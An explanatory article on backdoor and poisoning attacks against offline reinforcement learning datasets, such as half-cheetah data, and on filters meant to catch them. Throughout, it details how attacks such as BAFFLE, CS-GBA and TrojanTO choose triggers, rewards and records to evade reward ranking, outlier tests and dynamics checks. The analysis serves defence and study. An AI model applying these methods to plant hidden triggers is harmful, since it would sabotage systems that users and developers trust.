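# Filtering poisoned trajectories from offline reinforcement learning datasets before training

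## Offline datasets, backdoors and what a filter has to do

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by rewarding it for good results. In the usual, online form, the program acts, receives a reward, adjusts and tries again. In offline reinforcement learning, the program trains on a fixed dataset of recorded experience, often someone else's, and attempts the real task only after training. This suits robotics, driving and medicine, where letting an untrained program experiment is expensive or dangerous.

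Offline reinforcement learning requires a lot of trust in the dataset. An attacker who alters a small part of it can plant a backdoor, so that the trained program passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a signal the attacker chose appears. Filtering means trying to find and delete the altered records before training the program that will be deployed.

### The data

The half-cheetah is a simulated robot with a front leg and a back leg, whose task is to run forward as fast as it can. The Farama Foundation's *Medium*, a public dataset for this robot, holds 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each step includes 17 numbers for the robot's state (the positions and velocities of its parts) and six for its action, one per joint.

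One such step is a *transition*: the state s, the action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. A *trajectory*, or episode, is the sequence of transitions from one run of the task, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. (During training most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1. When researchers score a finished policy they usually add the rewards up undiscounted.)

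A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, typically a neural network. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the recorded data, and it can also be a person with a joystick or a hand-written controller. People who train on the data often don't know what the behaviour policy was.

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released what became the standard benchmark datasets for offline learning, and sorted several of the robot ones by the skill behind them. For the *medium* grade they trained a policy online, stopped early and recorded a million steps of the result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, put the score of such a policy at roughly a third of an expert's. *Medium-replay* holds everything the policy did in training until it reached the medium level, early stumbling included: 101,000 transitions for the half-cheetah. *Medium-expert*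 mixes medium and expert data in equal parts, two million transitions altogether. To compare results across robots, Fu and colleagues put every score on a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

A policy that acts at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

Medium-replay and medium-expert are *mixed-quality datasets*, meaning that several behaviour policies of differing skill collected them. Almost any dataset pooled from volunteers is also mixed-quality. Filtering these datasets is harder because a poisoned episode and an unskilled but unpoisoned one can both look unusual next to the rest.

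How much harm an altered record does depends on how the training algorithm uses it. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes *behaviour cloning* as learning to reproduce an expert demonstrator's behaviour. The method trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state and ignores rewards. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), estimates the return that would follow each action and keeps the estimates low for actions missing from the data, so that the policy does not favour untried actions. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), estimates the value of the better recorded actions without evaluating unrecorded ones, then clones the recorded actions with more weight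 on the good ones. *Decision Transformer*, the method of Chen and colleagues, does not estimate values. It uses a sequence model to predict the next action from recent states, recent actions and the return still to come, and at run time the user specifies a high return.

CQL and IQL both learn by shrinking the *TD error* (temporal-difference error), the gap between a value estimate and the reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state:

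TD error = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the estimated return from s′ onward. A falsified reward raises the estimate for its own step and, through V(s′), can also raise the estimates for the steps that lead to it.

Behaviour cloning is vulnerable to backdoors even though it uses no rewards that an attacker could falsify. Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted backdoors in cloned policies with simple edits to the demonstrations. A filter that only examines rewards could not detect these edits.

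### Backdoors and the people who can plant them

A *backdoor* is harmful behaviour that a trained policy shows only when a *trigger* is present, and the trigger is a pattern in the observed state. In a driving task, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, the first backdoor attack on offline datasets, used a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image. For the half-cheetah a trigger can be a few sensor readings set to fixed values. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, write the operation as

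g(s) = (1 − m) ⊙ s + m ⊙ τ

where m is a list of 17 zeros and ones marking the readings to overwrite, τ holds the values to write there, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With three ones in m, the other fourteen readings pass through untouched.

The *poisoning rate*, ε, is the fraction of records in the dataset that the attacker altered. Gong and colleagues chose 10%. *CS-GBA* (2026), a later attack, uses only 5%. In a dataset of a million transitions, that is 100,000 and 50,000 altered records, respectively.

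Ordinary testing does not find a backdoor. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review of the field, give the reason: without the trigger the bad behaviour stays dormant, so the score on clean test cases looks as it should. Someone who knows the trigger can measure the damage directly, as the relative drop in return:

performance drop = (R − R_g) / |R|

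with R the average return in normal running and R_g the average return when the trigger appears. The defender normally lacks the one thing this calculation needs.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor poisoning requires control of both the training data and the test data. The attacker has to alter the dataset and later place the trigger, such as a small sign by the road, where the deployed policy will observe it.

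Gaining access to the dataset may be the easier half of an attack. Gong and colleagues treat anyone who can alter and publish a dataset, including its maintainers, as a possible attacker. In open robotics, that covers many people. Cadene and colleagues report that by September 2025, more than 2,200 individual contributors had openly shared over 16,000 robot datasets in the format of one software library. *SmolVLA* (2025) trained its robot model on 481 community datasets, selected by robot type, number of episodes, overall data quality and frame coverage. These are sensible checks for usefulness, but a carefully poisoned dataset could pass all of them.

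The attacker in this literature needs little inside knowledge. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker is a legitimate contributor who uploads trajectories to a pooled dataset, trains a weak policy on a small public sample, and knows nothing about the victim's algorithm, settings or network. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also considers a malicious processor who handles the data between collection and use and makes only a few small changes to avoid detection.

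Wang and colleagues also let the attacker ask the data provider to delete some of the uploaded trajectories, as privacy rules sometimes allow. Their attacker contributes two batches that share a trigger. One batch pairs the trigger with bad actions and the other pairs it with good actions, and both carry high rewards. In the settings they tested, the batch with good actions mostly suppresses the backdoor until the attacker has that batch deleted, and then the backdoor takes effect. A filter that deleted the good batch and missed the bad one would presumably have the same effect, so deleting only some of the suspicious records does not always make the dataset safer.

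What a filter can delete also depends on how the attacker spreads the changes. An attacker who uploads whole trajectories at ε = 1% contributes ten of the 1,000 episodes in the half-cheetah dataset. Gong and colleagues instead picked individual transitions at random. At 1%, that puts ten altered steps in the average episode, and the chance that a given episode has none is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A defender who deleted every trajectory containing a poisoned transition would then almost certainly delete the whole dataset.

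Defenders have the dataset itself, and some also have a *trusted reference set*, a small dataset that they know to be clean, perhaps because they recorded it themselves. Defenders usually don't know the trigger, and they don't know ε, which may be zero.

### Score, threshold, deletion

A filter scores each record, sets a threshold and deletes the records on the wrong side of it. The same method is also used outside security. Chen and colleagues, for instance, ran behaviour cloning on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, ranked by episode return. Here the return is the score and the percentage sets the threshold.

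They also acknowledged that this is not a practical method, because choosing the right percentage requires testing the resulting policies in the environment, which an offline learner cannot do. A poison filter has the same problem, but worse, because even a defender with a simulator learns little from testing a backdoored policy, which performs well until the trigger appears.

A filter can instead fix a *removal budget*, the number or fraction of records to delete, and remove the most suspicious records first. Choosing a sensible budget still involves a guess, because it depends on ε.

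Filters also differ in where the score comes from. Some compute it from the raw data, for example by measuring how far a state lies from its nearest neighbours or checking whether the recorded reward fits its state and action. These filters can run before anyone has trained a policy.

To apply an activation filter, the defender first trains a temporary policy on the entire dataset, including any poisoned records. The defender then runs every record through that policy and saves the *activations*, the internal outputs of a neural network layer for a given input. The defender deletes the records whose activations stand apart from the rest, discards the policy and trains a new one on what remains. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both work this way. Defenders who use them hope that a network that has learned to respond to a trigger will show it in its activations, even where the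 trigger is hard to spot in the raw numbers. Gao and colleagues distinguish inspecting data from inspecting a model. Activation filters use a model, but they still produce a list of records to delete.

Filtering by a throwaway policy's activations requires a second training run and depends on the attack having worked on that policy. If the policy never learned the backdoor, there is no particular reason to expect its activations to separate poisoned records from clean ones.

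### Counting the mistakes

*Precision* is the share of flagged records that are poisoned. *Recall* is the share of poisoned records that the filter flags. The *F1 score* combines them into one number that is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A third quantity, the *false-positive rate*, is the share of clean records that the filter flags by mistake. Of the three, this is the one that causes problems, even when it is small.

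Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of the million half-cheetah transitions. That leaves 10,000 poisoned records and 990,000 clean ones. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, which sounds respectable, catches 9,000 of the poisoned records. It also deletes 5% of 990,000, or 49,500 clean ones. Of the 58,500 records it removes, 9,000 are poisoned, so its precision is about 15%. In general, for recall ρ and false-positive rate φ,

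precision = ερ / (ερ + (1 − ε)φ)

and when ε is small the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, looks very different at the poisoning rates that attack papers tend to use:

| Poisoning rate ε | Poisoned records caught | Clean records deleted | Precision | F1 | Poisoned records left (share of remaining data) |
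|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 0.26 | 1,000 (0.11%) |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% | 0.63 | 5,000 (0.55%) |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 0.77 | 10,000 (1.16%) |

The F1 score triples from the top row to the bottom because more of the records are poisoned, not because the filter has improved. The filter also leaves ten times as many poisoned records behind. An F1 score measured at 10% poisoning is therefore a poor guide to performance at 1%. To reach 90% precision at 1% with the same recall, the filter could raise no more than 1,000 false alarms among the 990,000 clean records, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. NIST describes a similar difficulty in cybersecurity, where anomaly detectors need low rates of both false positives and false negatives.

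A removal budget can limit precision however well the filter scores records. If the defender deletes 50,000 records and only 10,000 in the dataset are poisoned, precision cannot exceed 20%. Calculating any of these figures also requires knowing which records are poisoned. Researchers know because they planted the poison, but a defender with 58,500 flagged records has no labels for them.

A precision of 15% is too low to justify accusing a contributor, but it might be tolerable for cleaning data, since the defender loses 5% of the clean records and cuts the poisoning rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Whether the remaining thousand poisoned records can still plant the backdoor depends on the attack. The harm from losing 5% of the clean records depends on which ones they are, and filters tend to flag unusual ones. In the half-cheetah medium-replay data, 5% is about 5,000 transitions, or five episodes.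 If those are the last five episodes before training stopped, the filter has probably removed some of the best running in the dataset.

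## Why low reward does not identify poisoned episodes

A half-cheetah with a backdoor runs badly when the trigger appears, but the episodes that taught it to do so need not have low returns. An attacker who can edit the dataset can record any reward, so a defender can't reliably remove poisoned episodes by ranking them by return and deleting the lowest. In the first backdoor attack on offline datasets, the poisoned records carry good rewards, and in several later attacks the attacker leaves the rewards unchanged.

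### Bad actions with good rewards

In BAFFLE, Gong and colleagues assume that the attacker can edit a dataset before someone else downloads it, and can do nothing else until the policy is in use. The attacker has no access to the victim's training run or to the robot, and does not know which algorithm the victim will choose. The attacker aims to reduce the policy's return as far as possible once the trigger appears, and does not need the policy to take any particular bad action.

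Gong and colleagues rejected two simpler attack designs based on low rewards. An attacker could add the trigger to good records and change their rewards from high to low. This would teach the policy to avoid certain actions when the trigger appears, but the policy might then choose another reasonable action. The attacker could instead find the lowest-reward actions in the dataset and promote them. But the behaviour policy was probably competent, so even these actions may do little harm.

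Their attacker instead trains a second policy on the same dataset with the objective reversed, so that it minimises the return. On the half-cheetah, an ideal policy of this kind runs backwards as fast as it can. This works better offline than online, where a robot that is learning to fail tends to fall over at once and never finds out how to fail from other positions. A fixed dataset already covers many positions. The attacker then rewrites each chosen record:

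(s, a, r) → (s + δ, a_w, r_h)

Here s + δ is the state with the trigger added, a_w is the action the bad policy would take in state s, and r_h is a high reward. An algorithm that maximises return learns from such records that a_w yields a high reward whenever the trigger is present.

Gong and colleagues set r_h to the 75th percentile of the clean rewards. A higher value was possible, but a large number of very high rewards would look suspicious. This choice makes the poisoned transitions hard to remove by filtering on reward. Suppose a dataset has a million transitions, of which 900,000 are clean and 100,000 are poisoned. A defender who deletes transitions from the lowest reward upwards removes about 675,000 clean ones before reaching the first poisoned one. Starting from the highest reward still removes about 225,000 clean ones first.

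(This version of the attack does leave a clue in the rewards, since all 100,000 altered records share exactly the same value. Where rewards vary continuously, a simple count of repeated values would expose them. An attacker could presumably prevent this by adding a little noise.)

Gong and colleagues tested the attack at ε = 10% on three simulated robots and a simulated lane-keeping car. They trained nine offline algorithms, including behaviour cloning, CQL and IQL, on each poisoned dataset. They measured each drop in performance on a scale where the deliberately bad policy scores zero, so a 100% drop would mean the trigger made the victim's policy as bad as that one.

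| Task | Transitions in dataset | Return of best clean policy | Return of deliberately bad policy | Average drop without trigger | Average drop with a 20-step trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2,000,000 | 3,559 | 252 | 9.6% | 63.2% |
| Half-cheetah | 1,000,000 | 4,706 | −374 | 0.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 1,000,000 | 3,596 | 137 | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane (car) | 100,000 | 440 | −143 | 0.7% | 47.4% |

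Without the trigger, the average loss over the four tasks is 3.4%, which a developer could easily attribute to an unlucky training run. The larger loss on hopper is partly due to one algorithm, BEAR, which lost about 35% there and gives erratic results on that task anyway.

For the robots, a 20-step trigger covers 2% of a 1,000-step episode. Showing the trigger on 20 separate steps, 50 steps apart, did much less damage (28.3%, 12.9% and 14.9% on the three robots). A robot can probably recover more easily from one bad movement than from twenty in a row. To check whether the trigger itself was confusing the policies, Gong and colleagues also showed it on every twentieth step. Clean policies lost 3.3% and poisoned ones 27.4%, so most of the harm came from the backdoor.

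The 20-step trigger reduced the performance of all nine algorithms, by 44.0% to 65.3% on average over the four tasks. The smallest drop was for an offline version of soft actor-critic, which had mostly failed to learn the tasks in the first place. CQL lost 49.5% and IQL 53.0%. Behaviour cloning lost 59.9% even though it ignores rewards, so pairing the trigger with a bad action was enough to poison it without the inflated reward.

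Later attacks also use high rewards. The attacker in *CS-GBA* pairs them with a subtler kind of bad action. Because of CQL's low estimates for untried actions, an outlandish action may fail to catch on however high its recorded reward. The attacker therefore starts from the recorded action and moves it a few small steps in the direction that most reduces its estimated value:

ã ← a − η∇ₐQ(s̃, a)

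Here s̃ is the state with the trigger, η is a small step size and ∇ₐQ is the direction in which changing the action raises the estimate fastest. The modified action is worse than the original but still close to it. The poisoned records then receive the maximum reward according to the method description, but the 75th percentile according to the pseudocode. The maximum would group them all at the top of a ranking by reward, while the 75th percentile would make them as hard to filter out by reward as BAFFLE's. Deleting the records with the lowest rewards would not remove them in either case.

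### Attacks that leave the rewards alone

Imitation data often has no rewards, as with the demonstrations that Kalra and colleagues poisoned. Without rewards, a defender cannot compute returns to rank episodes, but can still judge them by other means, such as whether the robot finished the task.

An attacker can also change only the actions in a dataset that does record rewards. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, look for the steps that contribute most to an episode's success and replace the actions there. To find those steps they adapt the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. With the steps of an episode as the team, the value of step i is

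φ(i) = Σ_C [ |C|! (|N| − |C| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where N is the set of all steps in the episode, the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out step i, and v(C) is the expected total score of the episode given the steps in C. The score does not come from rewards. It comes from a network that He and colleagues train on a small expert dataset to tell expert actions from worse ones. A second network then generates the replacement actions.

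On the half-cheetah medium-expert data, this attack cut CQL's normalised score from 92.8 to 18.7, while replacing actions at randomly chosen steps cut it only to 43.4. On the Walker2D data, the attack cut Decision Transformer's score from 107.7 to 27.6, compared with 53.7 for random steps. He and colleagues do not give a poisoning rate, so these figures cannot be compared with BAFFLE's. Their attack also has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, and ordinary testing would reveal it because the policy performs badly all the time. However, a backdoor attacker could choose records in the same way.

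Changing only the recorded actions leaves every episode's return unchanged, so ranking episodes by return gives the same order for the clean and poisoned datasets. If the attack targets the most valuable steps, keeping only the top 10% of episodes by return could even raise the proportion of poisoned records, because those steps are probably mostly in the better episodes. The altered records do contain a mismatch, since the next state still reflects the original action, but this mismatch doesn't affect the return.

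Attackers can also make rewards falsely low. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the learning algorithm and must keep changes small, both in each record and in total. The attacker finds good and bad policies that the dataset covers, then alters the rewards so that the good ones look bad and the bad ones look good. Some poisoned records therefore show good behaviour with a low reward. A defender who deleted low-return episodes might remove that good behaviour and so help the attacker.

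Rewards matter even less to models such as Decision Transformer, which learn to predict recorded actions. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in Decision Transformer and two related models. They found that varying the reward attached to the attacker's chosen action had almost no effect on how often the backdoor worked or on normal performance, while the choice of trigger and action made a large difference.

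Another reason a dataset filter cannot catch TrojanTO is that the attack happens after the model has been trained. The attacker trains the finished model further on ten trajectories, adding the trigger and the chosen action to some steps. On average over six tasks and three kinds of model, the backdoored models produced the chosen action in 71.9% of trials and kept 91.4% of their normal performance. Dai and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.3%, which is ten trajectories divided by 3,318, the average number in their six datasets. For the half-cheetah's 1,000 trajectories, it would be 1%. Both percentages compare the attacker's ten trajectories with the size of a dataset, but the victim's training data contains no altered records. The attacker can record the ten trajectories by running the finished model a few times, so even a perfect filter on the original dataset would find nothing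 to remove.

Dai and colleagues also tested which trajectories are most effective to poison. They scored each attack from 0 to 1, with a high score only if the backdoor works and the agent otherwise performs normally. On the hopper, poisoning long trajectories scored 0.67, randomly chosen ones 0.34 and the shortest ones 0.13. On Walker2D, the scores were 0.99, 0.94 and 0.40. Episodes for these two robots end early when the robot falls, so a short trajectory is usually a failed one. The choice made no difference for the half-cheetah, whose episodes all last 1,000 steps. At least for this attack, poison works best in episodes that went well.

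The usual assumption that poisoned episodes have low rewards is correct in one case. An attacker could put the trigger in view, operate the robot badly and upload the recording with its true, low rewards. Behaviour cloning would copy the bad actions, but CQL should learn from the rewards that those actions have low value, and IQL should give them little weight in its cloning step. Such poison is therefore mainly a threat to algorithms that ignore rewards.

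### Most poor episodes are innocent

Even when every poisoned episode has a low return, a low return is weak evidence of poisoning. What the defender needs is the probability that an episode is poisoned given that it is poor:

P(poisoned | poor) = εq / (εq + (1 − ε)b)

This is the earlier formula for precision, with "the return is low" as the test and ε counted in episodes. The recall is q, the share of poisoned episodes with a low return, and the false-positive rate is b, the share of clean episodes with a low return.

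Suppose a mixed-quality dataset has 2,000 episodes. The attacker poisoned 20 of them, all with low returns, and another 600 have low returns because an unskilled policy or person produced them. Then ε is 1%, q is 1 and b is 600/1,980, or about 30%. The probability that a low-return episode is poisoned is 20/620, or 3.2%. That is about three times the rate in the whole dataset, but 97% of the low-return episodes are still clean. Deleting all 620 would remove the poison along with 600 clean episodes. If the defender could remove only 20 episodes and chose them at random from the 620, they would catch fewer than one poisoned episode on average.

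A defender could do better by starting with the worst episodes, if the poisoned ones are worse than the clumsy ones. This may be the case if the attacker just recorded a policy trained to fail. But a dataset that includes early training also contains some terrible episodes that aren't poisoned. An attacker can also insert 20 steps of bad behavior into an otherwise good episode, which leaves most of the return intact.

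The result depends heavily on b, the fraction of clean episodes with low returns. If one competent policy had produced all the clean episodes and only 1% of them were poor, there would be about 20 poor clean episodes and 20 poisoned ones. An episode with a low return would then have a 50% chance of being poisoned, and deleting all the poor episodes would remove only about 20 clean ones.

If the attacker writes high rewards instead, q is zero. Deleting the 600 low-reward episodes then removes none of the 20 poisoned ones, and the poisoning rate rises from 1% (20 of 2,000) to 1.4% (20 of 1,400).

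### What the poor episodes are good for

The effect of losing 600 clean episodes depends on the training algorithm. Many of them harm behaviour cloning, which copies bad actions as readily as good ones. On the hopper medium-replay data, cloning every episode gives a normalised score of about 30, while cloning only the top 10% by return gives about 70. But algorithms that use rewards, such as CQL and IQL, can learn things from poor episodes that cloning cannot. Both score around 95 when trained on the whole dataset.

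Low-reward episodes are useful partly because they widen a dataset's coverage. A deployed robot will sometimes reach states that a skilled policy rarely visits, and these episodes may be the only ones that show what happens next. The attacker in BAFFLE benefits from the same variety, which makes it possible to train a policy that fails from many different states.

Poor episodes also show which actions fail. If every driver in a dataset brakes in good time, the dataset contains no evidence that braking late is worse. CQL's low value estimates for untried actions are a sensible precaution, but recorded failures are more informative because CQL also penalizes untried actions that would have worked well.

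Finally, an algorithm can join good parts of different episodes. Imagine a maze in which the only reward is at the exit. In one episode, the robot goes from the entrance to a junction, takes a wrong turn and never gets out, so the episode's return is zero. In another, the robot starts in a side passage, passes the same junction and reaches the exit. Neither episode contains the whole route from entrance to exit, but an algorithm that estimates values can work it out. The successful episode gives the junction a high value, and the V(s′) term in the TD error carries that value back along the first half of the failed episode. If a defender deletes the failed episode for its low return, the dataset no longer contains a route from the entrance to the junction.

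### When every episode contains poison

Choosing which episodes to delete makes sense only if some episodes are clean. Whether BAFFLE leaves any clean depends on how it selects data to poison, which Gong and colleagues describe in two ways. In their description of the method and their pseudocode, they replace individual transitions chosen at random, but in an appendix responding to reviewers, they write that they sample episodes at random. Dai and colleagues altered 10% of the trajectories when they ran a version of the attack for comparison.

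If the attacker alters whole episodes, the half-cheetah dataset has 100 poisoned episodes and 900 clean ones, and deleting by episode is at least possible. But deleting the episodes with the lowest returns would tend to remove clean ones. Every step of a poisoned episode would carry the 75th-percentile reward, which would probably give the episode one of the higher returns in a dataset collected by a single policy. A reward that stays constant throughout an episode would be a better sign of poisoning than a low return.

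If the attacker alters single transitions at random, as the pseudocode specifies, the chance that a 1,000-step episode is clean, already about 1 in 23,000 at 1% poisoning, falls at 10% to

0.9^1,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶

The average 1,000-step episode contains 100 poisoned steps, and nearly all have between 80 and 120. Even a 200-step episode has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing no poisoned steps. For half of the 1,000-step episodes to contain none, the attacker would have to alter no more than about 0.07% of the transitions.

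Spreading the poison this way barely affects the ranking by return. Suppose the 75th-percentile reward is 5, and the attacker overwrites 100 typical steps in each 1,000-step episode, giving each of those steps that reward. The return of a poor episode that averages 1 per step rises from 1,000 to 1,400, while that of an excellent episode that averages 6 per step drops from 6,000 to 5,900. The gap narrows, but the order stays the same, and both episodes contain the same amount of poison.

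The calculation does not apply directly to *CS-GBA*, whose attacker picks the transitions with the largest TD errors. These transitions may cluster in certain episodes, for example around a stumble, and be absent from others.

When poisoned steps are scattered through the dataset, a defender has to delete them individually, using some score other than the reward. Gong and colleagues tried two filters based on activations, which missed most of the poisoned steps. CQL and IQL can train on the remaining data because they can learn from single transitions. Decision Transformer is harder to protect because it learns from unbroken stretches of an episode. Dai and colleagues used stretches of 20 steps. If 10% of steps are poisoned at random, only about 12% (0.9^20) of these stretches contain no poison, and deleting the poisoned steps would leave gaps in the rest.

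## Outlier tests on transitions and trajectories

An attacker who overwrites a recorded action can leave the episode's return unchanged, but the recorded next state still results from the original action. Outlier tests look for mismatches like this by scoring how badly each record fits the rest of the data. Researchers have tried few of these tests on poisoned offline datasets, so the arguments for or against most of them are based on reasoning about how the attacks work.

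### Unusual states

The simplest test is a range check, which treats each sensor reading separately. It flags a record if, for any reading j,

|s_j − μ_j| / σ_j > k

where μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of that reading over the dataset and k is a cutoff, often 3. This could expose a careless trigger, such as a joint velocity that no joint ever reaches. It also flags falls, sensor glitches and the clumsy early episodes of a mixed-quality dataset.

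The defender usually has to estimate μ_j and σ_j from the same data that contains the poison, which can hide even an absurd trigger. Suppose an attacker fixes one reading at D standard deviations from its clean mean in a fraction ε of the records. Those records shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation, so their own score z becomes

z² = (1 − ε)D² / (1 + εD²)

Poisoned readings can hide from a z-score test because they shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation used to compute the score. If 10% of readings are poisoned and all share a value 10 clean standard deviations from the clean mean, each scores only 2.9. Moving them farther out never raises the score to 3, so a cutoff of 3 catches none of them. If only 1% are poisoned, the same readings score 7.0 and are easy to catch. A defender can largely avoid this problem by using the median and the interquartile range, which 10%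 poisoning barely changes.

A fixed trigger also produces many exactly repeated values, as BAFFLE's fixed reward does, and counting repeats could expose the trigger even when its value is within the normal range. But clean data contains some repeats too. For example, the standard Hopper and Walker2D simulators cap velocity readings at ±10. An attacker can also add noise to the trigger so that its values no longer repeat exactly.

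Range checks miss odd combinations of ordinary readings. The Mahalanobis distance allows for them by using the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each reading and how each pair varies together. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of anomaly detectors for reinforcement learning, write it as

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is a state or a whole transition, and the small term λI keeps the calculation stable. Take two readings, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9. With λ at zero, a record at (2, 2) scores 4.2, while one at (2, −2) scores 80, although both pass the range check.

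This test assumes that normal data forms one roughly elliptical cloud. A mixed-quality dataset may have separate clouds for running, falling and lying upside down, so the test can flag all the data from a legitimate behavior. Poison in the data also distorts the estimated mean μ and covariance Σ, just as it distorts the range check.

Nearest-neighbour tests drop the single-cloud assumption and score a record by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values of random readings and counts how many splits it takes to leave a record on its own:

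score = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of splits for that record and c is the typical number for a sample of that size. A score near 1 means the record was easy to isolate. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) uses an isolation forest for quality control on offline data, discarding unrealistic generated trajectories before adding the rest to the dataset.

Both tests work best when poisoned records are rare. If 100,000 records share a trigger, the ten nearest neighbours of a poisoned record are probably poisoned too, so the record appears to lie in a well-populated region. An unpoisoned record of a severe stumble that happened only once has no close neighbours and may get a higher outlier score.

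Poisoning can do much more damage when it also corrupts the outlier detector. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) shows this in an experiment on telling images of handwritten 1s from 7s. With 30% poisoning, an attack that also corrupted the detector raised the error rate to 40%, while the calculated upper limit was 7% when the poison could not affect the detector.

### Steps that do not add up

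A transition can be physically impossible even when its state looks familiar. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from a hopper trajectory generated by a learned model. At one point the transitions closely resembled the training data but the predicted movement was wrong, while at another the movement was right but the states and actions were unfamiliar. A test for unusual states would flag only the second case.

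Suppose a knee joint turns from 0.20 to 0.30 radians in the 0.05 seconds between two steps, an average of 2 radians per second. The recorded velocities at the start and end are 1.8 and 2.2, which agree with that. An attacker then overwrites the first velocity with 6.0 as part of a trigger. If knee velocities in the dataset run from −15 to 15, the new value passes a range check. A consistency check compares the velocities with the change in angle:

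c = |(q′ − q)/Δt − (v + v′)/2|

Here q and q′ are the two angles, v and v′ are the two velocities, and Δt is the time between steps. The original record scores 0. The altered one scores |2 − 4.1| = 2.1, which would stand out if most clean steps scored below 0.3.

This example uses invented numbers and is not a test on poisoned offline data. The closest measurement comes from Mittag and colleagues, who shuffled some of a simulated lunar lander's readings in time, so that each kept its usual range but no longer matched the others. A detector based on short windows of data reached an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered record scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But they had fitted the detector to clean trajectories, and they shuffled the readings over the last two-thirds of each episode, which is a much cruder change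 than editing one step.

Unpoisoned steps can also fail the consistency check. Suppose the knee turns at 6 radians per second for 0.04 seconds, the foot hits the ground, and the knee rebounds at −1 radian per second for the last 0.01 seconds. The knee has turned 0.23 radians, an average of 4.6 radians per second, while the mean of the first and last velocities is 2.5, so the score is again 2.1. A running robot hits the ground on every stride, so a defender using this formula would get many false alarms.

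An even simpler check is possible because many datasets store each state twice, once as the next state of one step and once as the state of the following step. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* that changing only one copy leaves a detectable inconsistency. BAFFLE's rewriting rule changes s and leaves s′ alone, so this check should expose the records it poisons wherever the file holds both copies. Only the first state of each episode has no earlier copy to match, which accounts for 1,000 states out of a million in the half-cheetah data. The check has no parameters to fit, so poison cannot distort it. However, an attacker can change both copies, and in a file that stores each state once, a single edit changes the state for both steps.

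Even then, the altered state has to fit the steps before and after it. To test this, a defender can train a dynamics model f to predict the next state and score each record by its residual:

e = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖

Unlike the knee formula, f can learn what normally happens when a foot hits the ground. A large residual could reveal a replaced action or an implausible trigger. Mittag and colleagues draw several predictions from each of several models and keep the smallest error, so a record scores high only if every prediction is far off. Clean records with large residuals include unusual falls, noisy readings, manoeuvres with few training examples, and resets stored by mistake as ordinary steps, where the robot seems to jump from the floor to its feet.

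The dynamics test works only if the attacker edited the data after recording it. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this transition-level poisoning and notes that the edits do not affect later steps of the trajectory. The test would miss an attacker who puts a real sign beside the road, drives badly and uploads the recording, because every recorded transition follows real physics.

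Training f on the poisoned dataset weakens the test. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) calls the general method a loss defence, which trains a model on all the data and then discards the points it fits badly. In BAFFLE's records, s′ is the state that followed the robot's usual action in s, so it remains fairly predictable from s alone. With 100,000 examples, a flexible network could learn to ignore the recorded action whenever the trigger is present, which would shrink the residuals.

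Hu and colleagues measured residuals on poisoned data under conditions that favoured the defender. Their victim is a robot that plans with a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings. It starts with a model trained on a million clean transitions and updates it with 5,000 new ones, and the attacker has altered the next state in up to 10% of these. The defender uses the original clean model as f and adds up the residuals along each trajectory with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

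g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k)

Here ν is the normal average residual and k is an allowance for noise. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.864 against a crude version of the attack, with 40% recall and a 6% false-positive rate. Against a stealthy version, the AUROC was 0.509 and recall was 8%. For a walking humanoid, the detector caught 10% of the stealthy poison at a 10% false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

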